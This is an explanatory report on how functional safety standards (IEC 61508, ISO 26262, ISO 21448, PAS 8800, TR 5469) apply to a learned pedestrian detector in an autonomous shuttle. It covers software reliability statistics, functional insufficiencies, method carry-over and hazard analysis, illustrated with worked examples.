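IEC 61508 connects the two meanings by allowing a manufacturer to consider the target met if the system satisfies all the requirements of the standard. This claim has attracted much criticism, and IEC itself concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The shuttle's manufacturer could thus claim fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for the whole function, although its calculation covered only the hardware. The methods may well prevent faults, but nobody has measured how many remain. DO-178C, which Lohn quotes, warns against quantifying the likelihood of software errors in the same way as random hardware failures.

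The gap can also lead engineers to improve the wrong part. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives the example of a system that fails if part C fails, or if a software component and its mechanical backup both fail. The failure rates are 10⁻⁵ for C and 10⁻² for the backup. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the software and its backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of C. But analysts often assume an implausibly low rate for the software, which makes C seem to be the main problem.

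Rushby and colleagues reply that a development process can support a probability indirectly. Careful development and checking give assessors confidence that software contains no dangerous faults at all. If p is the probability that it has none, and q is the probability that faulty software fails on any one demand, then:

probability of no failure in n demands = p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ

If p is 0.9 and q is one in 10,000, the chance of no failure in 10,000 demands is about 94%. This chance never falls below 90%, however large n becomes, because software without faults does not fail.

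Assessors must also allow for the possibility that the software is faulty, which they do by observing it operate without failures. For p above 0.9, Rushby and colleagues find that assessors need to see about a tenth as many failure-free demands as they want to predict. An aircraft type may make 10⁸ flights or more in its lifetime but only about 1,000 test flights before certification. Rushby and colleagues therefore suggest that certification relies on having enough evidence for the first six months with a small fleet, and that experience from those months supports the next six. The shuttle's operator could do the same by running a single shuttle before buying more.

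This explains how process evidence could justify a prediction, but the result depends on p, which no one had measured. In 2014 Rushby and colleagues only proposed measuring it, partly by asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail. The argument also applies only to software that might be free of faults.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the statistical approach altogether. They argue that methods for random hardware failures make unwarranted assumptions about software and lead to overly optimistic failure rates. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that their examples break the conditions of the model they criticise, a series of independent trials with the same probability of failure each time. This defends the mathematics, but an assessor still has to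 show that the conditions hold. They might not hold for the shuttle, since a week of fog would produce many similar, difficult encounters in a row.

The best evidence that careful development works comes from aircraft. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, infers from accident statistics that critical computer systems on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 have achieved about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour over hundreds of millions of hours in service. The writer doubts that anyone could have demonstrated this rate before certification. The record supports the methods as aviation applies them, but it does not prove that a manufacturer new to them will do equally well.

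### The next editions

The third edition of IEC 61508 will not settle this dispute, since the 2025 draft of its first part keeps the claim that meeting all the requirements is enough. The draft distinguishes more clearly between the level that a function requires and the systematic capability that its parts achieve, which is the confidence justified by their development. It also sets minimum levels of independence for the people who check the work. The new software part adds requirements for regression testing (repeating tests after a change), and IEC has moved its guidance on data-driven systems into a separate annex. Voting on the first part has now closed, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

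ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, is further behind. A ballot on the draft third edition of part 8, ISO's *Road vehicles*, opened on 14 October 2026 and runs until early January 2027. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027, but comments from the ballot could still delay it.

### What the method presupposes

Both standards work best when engineers can fully specify what a safety function should do. A tester can check whether the controller brakes when the detector reports someone 5 metres ahead, because the specification defines the correct response. The detector has no specification that defines the correct output for each camera image.

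The hardware calculation also depends on a known safe state. In it, 99% of the computer's dangerous failures count as under control because the shuttle stops when it detects them. On a level crossing, where stopping is unsafe, those failures remain dangerous.

Finally, the intended behaviour has to be safe. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions and expressly excludes the "nominal performance" of a vehicle's electronics. The shuttle's hardware would still have a calculated rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour even if the detector, without malfunctioning, overlooked the man in the dark coat every evening.

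## Unsafe behaviour when nothing has malfunctioned

ISO 26262 is of little help if the shuttle's detector works as its developers built it, with nothing to repair, and still fails to detect a pedestrian. Suppose a woman in a reflective raincoat steps into the road at dusk, in light rain. The headlights make her wet coat flare in the camera image, and the detector misses her because it was trained on very few images like this.

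ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with such cases. The intended functionality is what the developers specified that the vehicle should do. Developers using ISO 26262 assume that this is safe, so they also use ISO 21448 to check it. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse and remote operators, such as the one in the shuttle's control room. It excludes cyberattacks and existing functions that engineers have trusted methods for checking, such as airbags.

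### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in a system's specification or performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour without any fault. The shuttle has an insufficiency of specification if its specification mentions people who walk, cycle or use wheelchairs but not people who kneel to pick something up. It has a performance insufficiency if its camera cannot resolve a dark figure beyond 4 metres.

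ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Its example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception. Similarly, the shuttle's detector could have its weakness for years without consequences until somebody in a reflective coat crosses at dusk.

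When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one part of the system, that part produces an output insufficiency, such as a missed detection. This may be enough to make the whole vehicle behave dangerously. The shuttle has only a camera, so if the camera misses the woman, nothing else will detect her. If the shuttle also had radar, it would hit her only if the radar missed her too.

The shortage of raincoat images also fits the definition of a cause of systematic failure, because its effect is deterministic and only correcting it will prevent the failure. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they need different countermeasures. For example, reviewing the detector's code more carefully would not add the missing images to its training data.

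### A fatal crash without a fault

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on hit a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The car's driver died. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) attributes the crash to a very rare combination of a white lorry, a brightly lit sky, and the lorry's height and angle relative to the car.

In September 2017, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) announced its finding that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, so the car neither warned the driver nor braked. The NTSB also found that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that the car's driver had relied too heavily on the automation. The car monitored its driver's attention through his contact with the steering wheel, a method the NTSB considered ineffective. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had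 already closed its own investigation without finding a defect in the system's design or performance.

The crash involved two of what ISO 21448, a later standard, calls functional insufficiencies. The car could not recognise crossing traffic, and it could not ensure that its driver was watching the road. ISO's example of such a combination is a highway assistant that steers wrongly while its driver-monitoring camera does not detect that the driver is inattentive.

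The two explanations of the crash lead to different remedies. If a rare combination of colours and angles caused the crash, developers should collect more images of white lorries. If the car could not recognise any crossing lorry, the crossing itself was the triggering condition, and the system should not have been available on that road. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions for which they had designed them, which fits the second explanation.

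### The four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The shuttle's might include the following:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A man in a grey jacket crosses at noon, and the detector finds him in every test | Low sun shines into the camera, and tests have shown that the detector then misses people |
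| **Unknown** | A woman carries a cello across the road, which nobody has tested, but the detector would find her | Somebody crosses in a reflective raincoat at dusk, and nobody has noticed the problem yet |

Development is meant to shrink both hazardous areas. Developers can make a known hazardous scenario safe by changing the system, restricting its use or handing control to a person. To deal with low sun, for example, they could fit a second sensor, keep the shuttle in its depot for half an hour around sunset, or have the operator take over.

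Engineers first have to find unknown hazardous scenarios. They analyse which conditions might trigger an insufficiency, then look for others in simulations, long test drives and reports from vehicles in service. Each discovery moves a scenario into the known hazardous area, so a growing list of known problems can indicate progress. But the length of the list is a poor measure of risk, because one problem that occurs every evening may matter more than fifty that each occur once in ten years.

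Nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown, but testers can estimate how often new ones turn up. Suppose they log 20,000 encounters with pedestrians, and eight triggering conditions occur exactly once each. By a standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next encounter involves a triggering condition they have not yet seen is about 8 / 20,000, or one in 2,500. If the shuttle meets 20 pedestrians an hour, it will meet a new triggering condition about every 125 hours. Its target allows less than one failure to brake in ten million hours. (The figures are illustrative, and the estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that traffic does not change.)

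Rueß and Burton object that collecting scenarios takes much effort and that developers have no clear way to tell when they have enough. ISO's answer is to set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and a validation target that shows whether the system meets it. This gives developers a stopping point, but the evidence still depends on whether their test drives resemble later traffic.

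### From root cause to unsafe output

ISO 21448 covers insufficiencies in any technology. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the specification also known as PAS 8800, adds a causal model for AI systems. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, describe its central step: a triggering condition exposes a fault or an insufficiency in an AI component, which then makes an error. The error can spread through the rest of the system. For the raincoat, the chain is:

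1. **Root cause:** The developers collected training images mostly in summer, so the data contain almost no wet reflective clothing at dusk.
2. **Insufficiency:** The trained detector is unreliable for people dressed this way.
3. **Triggering condition:** The headlights shine on the woman's wet coat.
4. **Error:** The detector marks nobody.
5. **Propagation:** The controller receives an empty list of pedestrians and calculates that the road is clear.
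6. **Unsafe output:** The shuttle continues at 15 km/h.

Developers can break the chain in several places. New training images address the root cause, and radar could keep the error from reaching the controller. An error may also be harmless if, for example, the detector finds the woman in the next image.

The same missed pedestrian can have other root causes, and the cause determines which standard applies. ISO extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems, and ISO 21448 to cover their functional insufficiencies.

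| Root cause | Type of problem | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A worn memory cell changes a number in the neural network | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262, with the additions in PAS 8800 |
| A programmer swaps red and blue in the software that prepares the images | Systematic fault in conventional software | ISO 26262 |
| The training data lack reflective clothing at dusk | Functional insufficiency | ISO 21448, with the additions in PAS 8800 |

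The second row needs no additions because components that are not AI models stay under ISO 26262, even if they belong to an AI system. The vehicle function as a whole also stays under ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains this division and applies it to a neural network that estimates the charge of a car battery. The network needed only ISO 26262 and PAS 8800, because ISO 21448 is intended for functions that rely on complex sensors. The shuttle has a camera, so it needs all three standards.

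PAS 8800 does not cover the hazard analysis. Its users must already know from the other two standards that failing to brake for a pedestrian is dangerous and what this requires of the detector.

Finding the root cause can be difficult. Priyadershi and colleagues applied seven kinds of disturbance, such as added fog or changed brightness, to 1,996 recorded driving clips and studied how a driving model's planned path changed. SHAP, a popular method that ranks input features by their contribution to an output, placed the actual disturbance among its top five features in only 52.9% of the silent failures they examined. They also fitted a causal graph, which is meant to show which variables affect which others. It linked only three of the seven disturbances to changes in the path, although a simple comparison of altered and unaltered clips showed an effect for all seven.

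The experiment covered only one driving model, so other systems might be easier to diagnose. But it suggests that developers should test a plausible causal chain before they rely on it. In the raincoat example, they could photograph the same woman in the same place wearing a matt coat. If the detector still misses her, the reflection was not the cause, and more images of reflective coats may not help.

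### Three sources of uncertainty

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) attributes functional insufficiencies to uncertainty in the environment, in observations of it, and in the technical system.

| Source | Example for the shuttle | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | People start using a new kind of electric scooter on the route | A narrower operational design domain; monitoring in service |
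| Observations | Raindrops blur the image, and the training data leave out some kinds of clothing | Additional sensors; more varied data |
| Technical system | The network responds differently to two almost identical images | Robustness tests; a model that suits the difficulty of the task |

More data can reduce only some of this uncertainty. Engineers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from variation in the world. For example, nobody can predict whether a raindrop will land on the part of the lens that shows a child. Uncertainty that comes from ignorance is called epistemic. The detector's trouble with raincoats is epistemic because suitable images would reduce it.

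Another difficulty is that the detector's specification is incomplete. Burton and Herd use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. Everyone involved wants the shuttle to stop for pedestrians, but it is very hard to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Developers therefore use examples, and Burton and Herd treat the chosen data as an implicit specification. This blurs ISO's distinction between insufficiencies of specification and of performance. The lack of raincoats in the data is a gap in the specification if the data define the task, but a limit of performance if the task is to find every pedestrian.

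Uncertainty also affects the evidence for safety. Burton and Herd describe the safety requirement as a contract: whenever an input meets the assumptions about the operational design domain, the output must meet certain guarantees. Since some errors will remain, the probability of breaking the contract must be low enough. In simplified form:

actual failure rate = Σ p(i) × fail(i)

estimated failure rate = failures in the test / inputs in the test

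Here p(i) is the probability of meeting input i in the domain, and fail(i) is 1 if the output breaks the guarantee and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows p(i) for every possible input, so the estimate treats each test input as equally likely.

Suppose the detector misses half of all people in reflective raincoats at dusk and 0.1% of everyone else. Suppose also that these people make up 0.02% of the test encounters but 2% of encounters on wet November evenings. The estimated miss rate would be about 0.11%, but the actual rate on those evenings would be about 1.1%, ten times as high. Testers could correct for this if they knew that raincoats mattered, as they can for darkness once they label the night scenes. Otherwise, a larger test of the same kind would only make them more certain of the wrong figure.

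Burton and Herd arrange uncertainty in a hierarchy. At the lower levels, it comes from chance and limited samples, and a confidence interval can describe it. At the higher levels, it concerns whether the evidence is complete and whether anyone understands the structure that produces the failures, and developers increasingly have to rely on judgement. They conclude that a safety argument needs qualitative reasoning as well as measurements, and that developers must keep refining it after the system enters service.

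### Whether AI needs new safety concepts

Engineers disagree about how much of this difficulty is due to AI. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) argues that much of it comes from the open world in which automated vehicles drive, because a vehicle with only hand-written rules would also meet situations its developers did not foresee. The paper treats other problems as specific to AI, including the quality of training data and networks that are too complex for people to understand.

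They recommend starting with the vehicle's behaviour, before asking what technology produces it. In their example, a pedestrian is about to step out from between two parked vehicles. The analysis proceeds as follows:

- The hazardous behaviour is driving past the parked vehicles too fast to stop.
- The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users.
- The specification is insufficient because it does not mention hidden areas that may contain people.
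- The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area.

The analysis up to this point is the same whether or not the vehicle uses AI. If it does, the analysis adds a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

Even a perfect detector cannot see through a parked van, but a shuttle can reduce the risk by slowing down when it passes one. Slowing from 15 to 8 km/h shortens its stopping distance from 5 metres to about 1.9. This would help whether the detector was a neural network or a set of rules.

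Rueß and Burton argue, by contrast, that traditional safety engineering does not apply to learning systems that act autonomously in open environments. They say the traditional approach relies on a human who can take over, behaviour predictable enough to test, a well-defined environment, and a complete specification before operation. They accept that engineers can keep the old methods by restricting the AI or adding a conventional safety channel that overrides it, but only for a fairly small class of systems. For the rest, they want systems to measure their own uncertainty and act on it. For example, a shuttle that measured high uncertainty about a bright patch on the road would slow down and gather more information before driving on.

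Several of these reasons support Nolte and colleagues. An emergency brake with hand-written rules also operates in an unpredictable environment and has to act faster than a human could take over. Rueß and Burton themselves separate problems caused by the difficulty of the task from those caused by the AI technique. Rueß and Burton's case is strongest for systems that keep learning in service, which Nolte and colleagues leave out. The shuttle's detector does not change between updates, so engineers can at least test the version that will run with passengers aboard.

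Starting from behaviour can show that the shuttle must stop for people in raincoats, but not how many of them the detector may miss or how to prove that it misses no more than that. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that connecting safety goals for the vehicle to performance figures for an AI component needs further research. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already made this connection.

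How much is new may also depend on the system. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* argues that the level of safety developers can demonstrate depends on the complexity of the task, the data and the model. Burton and Herd cite an earlier project whose function and model were simple enough for a convincing safety argument. Language models in vehicles are at the other extreme, and *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO 21448 and PAS 8800 incomplete for them.

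PAS 8800 is a compromise. It extends the existing standards instead of replacing them, but includes an analysis of where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning. ISO has marked both ISO 21448 and PAS 8800 for revision and is preparing a series of full standards on AI in road vehicles. The draft scope of the first part, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, refers to "AI errors", whereas PAS 8800 lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors separately.

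## How far functional safety rules carry over to learned components

Much of ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 consists of rules for writing programs. The shuttle's controller is a program, so its developers can follow these rules. For the learned detector, some of the rules apply unchanged, others need to be reinterpreted, and the rest do not apply.

### Where the old assumptions fail

Both standards expect testers to check software step by step against a written specification, but the detector's training images largely replace that specification. TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), warns that such images contain no individual statements a tester could trace. If the detector misses a man on crutches, the tester has no written requirement about crutches to consult and can only search the images for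 them.

Engineers cannot find out how the detector responds to people on crutches by reviewing its design, because nobody can tell this from its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Engineers also usually give each hazard its own countermeasure and test it separately, but they cannot do this if retraining the network for crutches also changes how it recognises everyone else.

Test coverage is also weaker evidence for a neural network than for a conventional controller. A branch in the controller's code usually corresponds to a case in its requirements, such as a pedestrian closer than 5 metres, so testing every branch covers every such case. A neural network does much the same multiplications and additions for every image. Testers could run nearly all of its code with one photograph of an empty road, without testing how it responds to pedestrians.

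Retraining can change every weight in the detector. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that training can produce a different network even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

### Counting the methods that still work

Salay and colleagues examined which methods in the software part of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 still make sense for machine learning. They found 75 methods, 34 of which concern single software units. They assumed that learned components would be units within a conventional, programmed architecture, like the detector in the shuttle. About 40% of the 34 unit-level methods did not apply at all. The table gives an example of each outcome.

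| Method | Purpose in a program | Use for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Engineers corrupt a value and observe what happens | Works directly: they break connections or change weights at random |
| Walk-through | Colleagues go through the code together and look for mistakes | Needs adapting: they first need a readable account of what the network responds to |
| No multiple use of variable names | Reviewers do not confuse two variables | Has no meaning: a network has no equivalent |

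Many of the methods that apply directly treat the software as a black box, so they work however it was built. But the highly recommended methods that carry over are mostly those for the lower ASILs, and the shuttle needs C or D. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should state each method's purpose. For example, a rule that required "accepted clarity increasing" techniques would leave developers to find one that suits a neural network.

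A year later, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 methods and calculated how much each obstacle costs. For each ASIL they used the score

S = Σ C(m) × R(m) / Σ R(m)

where C(m) is 1 if method m still works and 0 if it does not, and R(m) is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. They then averaged the scores over the four ASILs.

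| Situation | Verification methods that remain | Testing methods that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable design | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but no readable design | 26% | 97% |

The detector has neither a full specification nor a readable design, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply to it. These fractions reflect how strongly the standard recommends each method, which may differ from how many faults the method finds. For example, losing the rule on variable names probably matters much less than losing inspection.

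Annex A of TR 5469 looks far more favourable, but it covers only the elements of an AI system that engineers can already develop under existing standards, such as the software libraries that run a network. It interprets the method tables of IEC 61508's software part for AI. Of the 152 entries in its 19 tables (some methods appear more than once), it labels only one "not appropriate", the design of software that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Many entries are less favourable for the trained model itself. The nine coding rules, which include limits on pointers and interrupts, apply to the libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to models. A limit on module size has to be set in nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code. The two reviews are compatible because Salay and colleagues assessed the network, while Annex A mostly covers the software around it.

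Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 is the gap analysis for machine learning, and another annex discusses how to identify software units inside a neural network. Unit testing methods can't be applied to a network until someone has decided what its units are.

According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test. If this advice covers every use of AI, it seems to rule out the detector, because the shuttle's braking function needs SIL 3. The full name of the standard's entry on AI, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", suggests that the advice covers only the use of AI to correct faults, not to recognise pedestrians. TR 5469 lists the entry as under review for future editions.

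### Specifying part of the task

Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers first ask whether they need machine learning, and use conventional programming for any safety requirement they can specify completely. They can't completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", because nobody can list every feature that makes something a pedestrian. But they can program "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which also covers pedestrians, using radar or laser sensors and ordinary signal processing.

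The shuttle could use such an obstacle detector to brake for people already in its path. But it also has to brake for people about to step into the road, and the detector cannot distinguish a child at the kerb from a litter bin. If the shuttle braked for both, it would keep stopping for roadside bins.

For the part that has to stay learned, Salay and Czarnecki recommend the strongest partial specification that developers can write, together with a specification of the data. A partial specification can contain:

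- **Sufficient conditions:** An upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is a pedestrian. (Somebody in a wheelchair is too, so the condition is not necessary.)
- **Necessary conditions:** A pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall.
- **Invariants:** If g is a change that should not matter, such as shifting the picture by one pixel, then F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I, where F is the classifier.

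Each of these statements covers an unlimited number of images, which no training set can do. Developers can use them to choose data, to guide training, and to check the detector's output on the road, for instance by flagging an error if the detector reports a pedestrian 4 metres tall. But the statements rely on words like "leg" and "head", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". Invariants avoid this problem because they refer only to changes in the image.

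### The classification in TR 5469

TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by usage level, which describes what the AI does in the system, and by how far existing methods can establish the AI's safety.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | The detector, whose output triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network that diagnoses brake wear for the mechanic |
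| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | A program that generates the controller's braking rules |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that makes no automatic decisions | A program that helps to design the brake-wear display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A planner that avoids crowded times, so the shuttle has to brake less often |
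| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A voice assistant for passengers, on a separate computer |

The second answer is a technology class. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, the standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, no suitable methods are known. One component can contain elements of different classes. For example, the libraries that run the detector may be Class I, while its trained model is Class II or III.

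| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus requirements suited to the level | No adequate methods known |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The combination ranks risk roughly, with Class III at level A1 as the worst case, but gives no probabilities. Level D is the only level at which the scheme allows learning to continue after the system goes into service.

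The shuttle's detector is at level A1, but its class is less certain. TR 5469 works through a similar case, a neural network that processes a vehicle's camera images, and puts it in Class II because methods exist for each property the network needs, such as robustness and interpretability. The same reasoning puts the detector in Class II, but the vehicle in the example also has radar and laser sensors, whereas the shuttle has only its camera. The classification also depends on assessors agreeing that the methods work well enough. A sceptical assessor could choose Class III, which would rule the detector out.

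The manufacturer could instead lower the usage level by fitting a radar that met the safety target on its own. The detector would then only add to the protection, and because its failure would no longer be critical, it would be at level C. It would not reach level D, because the better the detector worked, the less often the radar would have to stop the shuttle.

Developers can easily choose too low a level. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that predicts how leaking hydrogen spreads and informs the operators. The paper assigns it level D because a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it. But if operators act on the predictions, or wait because a prediction reassures them, the AI changes how often the shutdown is needed. TR 5469 gives such a change as its example of level C.

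### Three stages, each with its own criteria

TR 5469 describes two ways to check a trained Class II model. Engineers can extract knowledge from it in a form people can understand, or judge it indirectly from how its developers built it. The first way is generally harder, but if it succeeded completely, engineers could treat the model as Class I.

The second way follows TR 5469's three-stage realization principle. The stages are acquiring data, turning data and human knowledge into a model, and processing inputs to produce outputs. For each stage, developers choose the properties they need, break these into topics, find methods for each topic, and set acceptance criteria. The table applies these steps to the detector, with illustrative criteria. The labelling method comes from TR 5469's camera example.

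| Stage | Property | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring data | Robustness | Photograph the same scenes with a clean lens and a wet one | People can recognise at least 99% of the pedestrians through the wet lens |
| Building the model | Specifiability | Two people label every image, and a third labels a random 10% again | The third person agrees about at least 99.5% of pedestrians |
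| Producing outputs | Verifiability | Independent testers stage encounters on the route | The detector finds everyone at least 5 metres away |

An overall argument then has to show that these criteria fit a general principle of acceptable risk, such as ALARP or MEM. This is the hardest step, because there is no obvious way to convert agreement between people who label images into failures per hour.

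### From information to requirements

Part 1 of the planned TS 22440 is to contain requirements on subjects that TR 5469 only describes, including properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures. According to its scope, ISO/IEC intends it for use with the applicable functional safety standards. The shuttle's manufacturer would therefore still need a SIL or an ASIL for the braking function.

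The series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Only Part 1 contains requirements, while Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. The *New Work Item Proposal*, which the British standards body BSI published for comment, says that the series is drafted by a joint group from the AI subcommittee SC 42 and SC 65A, the committee behind IEC 61508. If both committees support the result, an assessor will find it harder to dismiss as the view of AI specialists.

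The series is not finished. Voting on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an early version that members can still change considerably.

### A battery inside a safety cage

The battery study by Skoglund and colleagues shows how to combine old and new rules in one design. A neural network estimates the battery's charge from voltage, current and temperature. If its estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

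The design puts the network in a "safety cage". A simple conventional monitor reads the voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate before the battery overheats. ISO 26262 applies to the monitor and PAS 8800 to the network. Skoglund and colleagues took the measures that ISO 26262 lists for sensors and assigned each to either the monitor or the network. They warn that the monitor must be able to intervene whichever way the network fails. Otherwise some of the safety requirements still apply to the network, and its developers have to show that it meets them.

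They then used fault injection, one of the older methods that carry over to learned components. In each run they fixed a single bit of one input at 0 or 1 and compared the network's estimates with those from correct data. Voltage faults caused the largest errors and temperature faults the smallest. An engineer who looked only at the inputs would have expected temperature faults to cause the largest errors, because fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data most.

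The effect of the fault also depended on the battery's charge. One voltage bit, stuck at 1, made little difference until the charge fell below about 44%, because above that level the bit was 1 anyway. A test that used only a nearly full battery would have missed the fault.

The experiment shows that the network needs protection from faulty inputs. Skoglund and colleagues left evaluating the monitor to later work, so they have not shown that it provides this protection. They also tested the network only while the battery was discharging, but overcharging happens during charging.

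### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027, will require some manufacturers of learned safety components to get an outside assessment. It covers warehouse robots but not road vehicles that need EU type approval. TR 5469 gives the example of a warehouse robot that uses cameras and a neural network to estimate distances, and stops if something comes too close.

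The Regulation singles out safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must take part in assessing their conformity, even if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. The same applies to a machine with such a system built in.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must also include hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves as intended. The machine must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. Software that performs safety functions must allow data about its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the data must remain available for a year.

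The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could mean only components that continue to learn in service, or it could include any component whose behaviour came from training. On the narrow reading, a network that stopped learning before it left the factory would be exempt from the mandatory outside assessment, although it is just as hard to specify and interpret as one that keeps learning. That reading is also hard to reconcile with TR 5469, which does not allow a component that learns in service to perform a safety function.

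### Extending the standards or replacing them

According to TR 5469, it is reasonable to start from the traditional safety lifecycle and adapt it to AI. PAS 8800 takes this approach for road vehicles, but acknowledges that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements. It therefore focuses on helping each project build its own argument that its AI is safe.

Sifakis (2018) argues in *Autonomous Systems* that the trend towards autonomy makes standards such as ISO 26262 obsolete, because they require conclusive evidence from a rigorous design method. To produce this evidence, engineers would have to translate broad goals into requirements they can check, and model the system and its surroundings faithfully. Sifakis considers both very difficult for autonomous systems, and treats learned components as black boxes that are not suited to such modelling.

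Traditional engineers also list harmful events and design a response to each. Sifakis doubts that such a list could be complete for an autonomous vehicle, because the right response depends on the circumstances. One typology sorts almost all the light-vehicle crashes in its data into 37 types, but a single type, "vehicle failure", already needs a long analysis.

Sifakis proposes systems that decide during operation how to use their resources to stay safe, but concedes that the conditions for designing them rigorously are far from met. An assessor who gave up ISO 26262 today would therefore have little to replace it with. The criticism also predates ISO 21448 and PAS 8800, which do not assume that a system is safe if nothing malfunctions.

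How far functional safety rules carry over to a learned component depends largely on whether a simpler device can catch its dangerous errors. This seems feasible for the battery, because voltage and temperature give warning of overheating regardless of the network's estimate. On the shuttle, radar could detect people already in the path, but it could not predict that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. For that task, the manufacturer still needs direct evidence that the detector works.

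## Hazard analysis for systems that learn

Before the shuttle's manufacturer can collect evidence that the detector works, it has to know which of the detector's mistakes could hurt someone and what might cause them. Engineers find this out through hazard analysis, whose classical techniques predate modern machine learning and work best when the designers know what each part should do.

### HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees

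| Technique | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | A diagram of the system and a list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late" | Deviations from what the designers intended, with causes, hazards and countermeasures |
| FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis) | A list of parts or process steps, and the ways in which each can fail | The effects of each failure, ranked by priority |
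| Fault tree analysis | One unwanted event | The combinations of failures that cause it, and its probability if theirs are known |

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of experts divides a system into nodes and combines each node's attributes with guide words. One node of the shuttle is the flow of data from the detector to the controller, and its main attribute is the list of pedestrians. "No" means that the list is empty although someone is in the road. "More" means that the list includes a lamp post, and "late" means that a pedestrian is added only when the shuttle is 4 metres away.

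The team next asks what could cause each deviation. If the node is the camera's cable, an electrician knows from experience that the cause could be a loose plug or a broken wire. If the node is the detector, the team can suggest dark coats, low sun or crutches, but it cannot tell from the network's design which of these are real causes or what is missing from the list.

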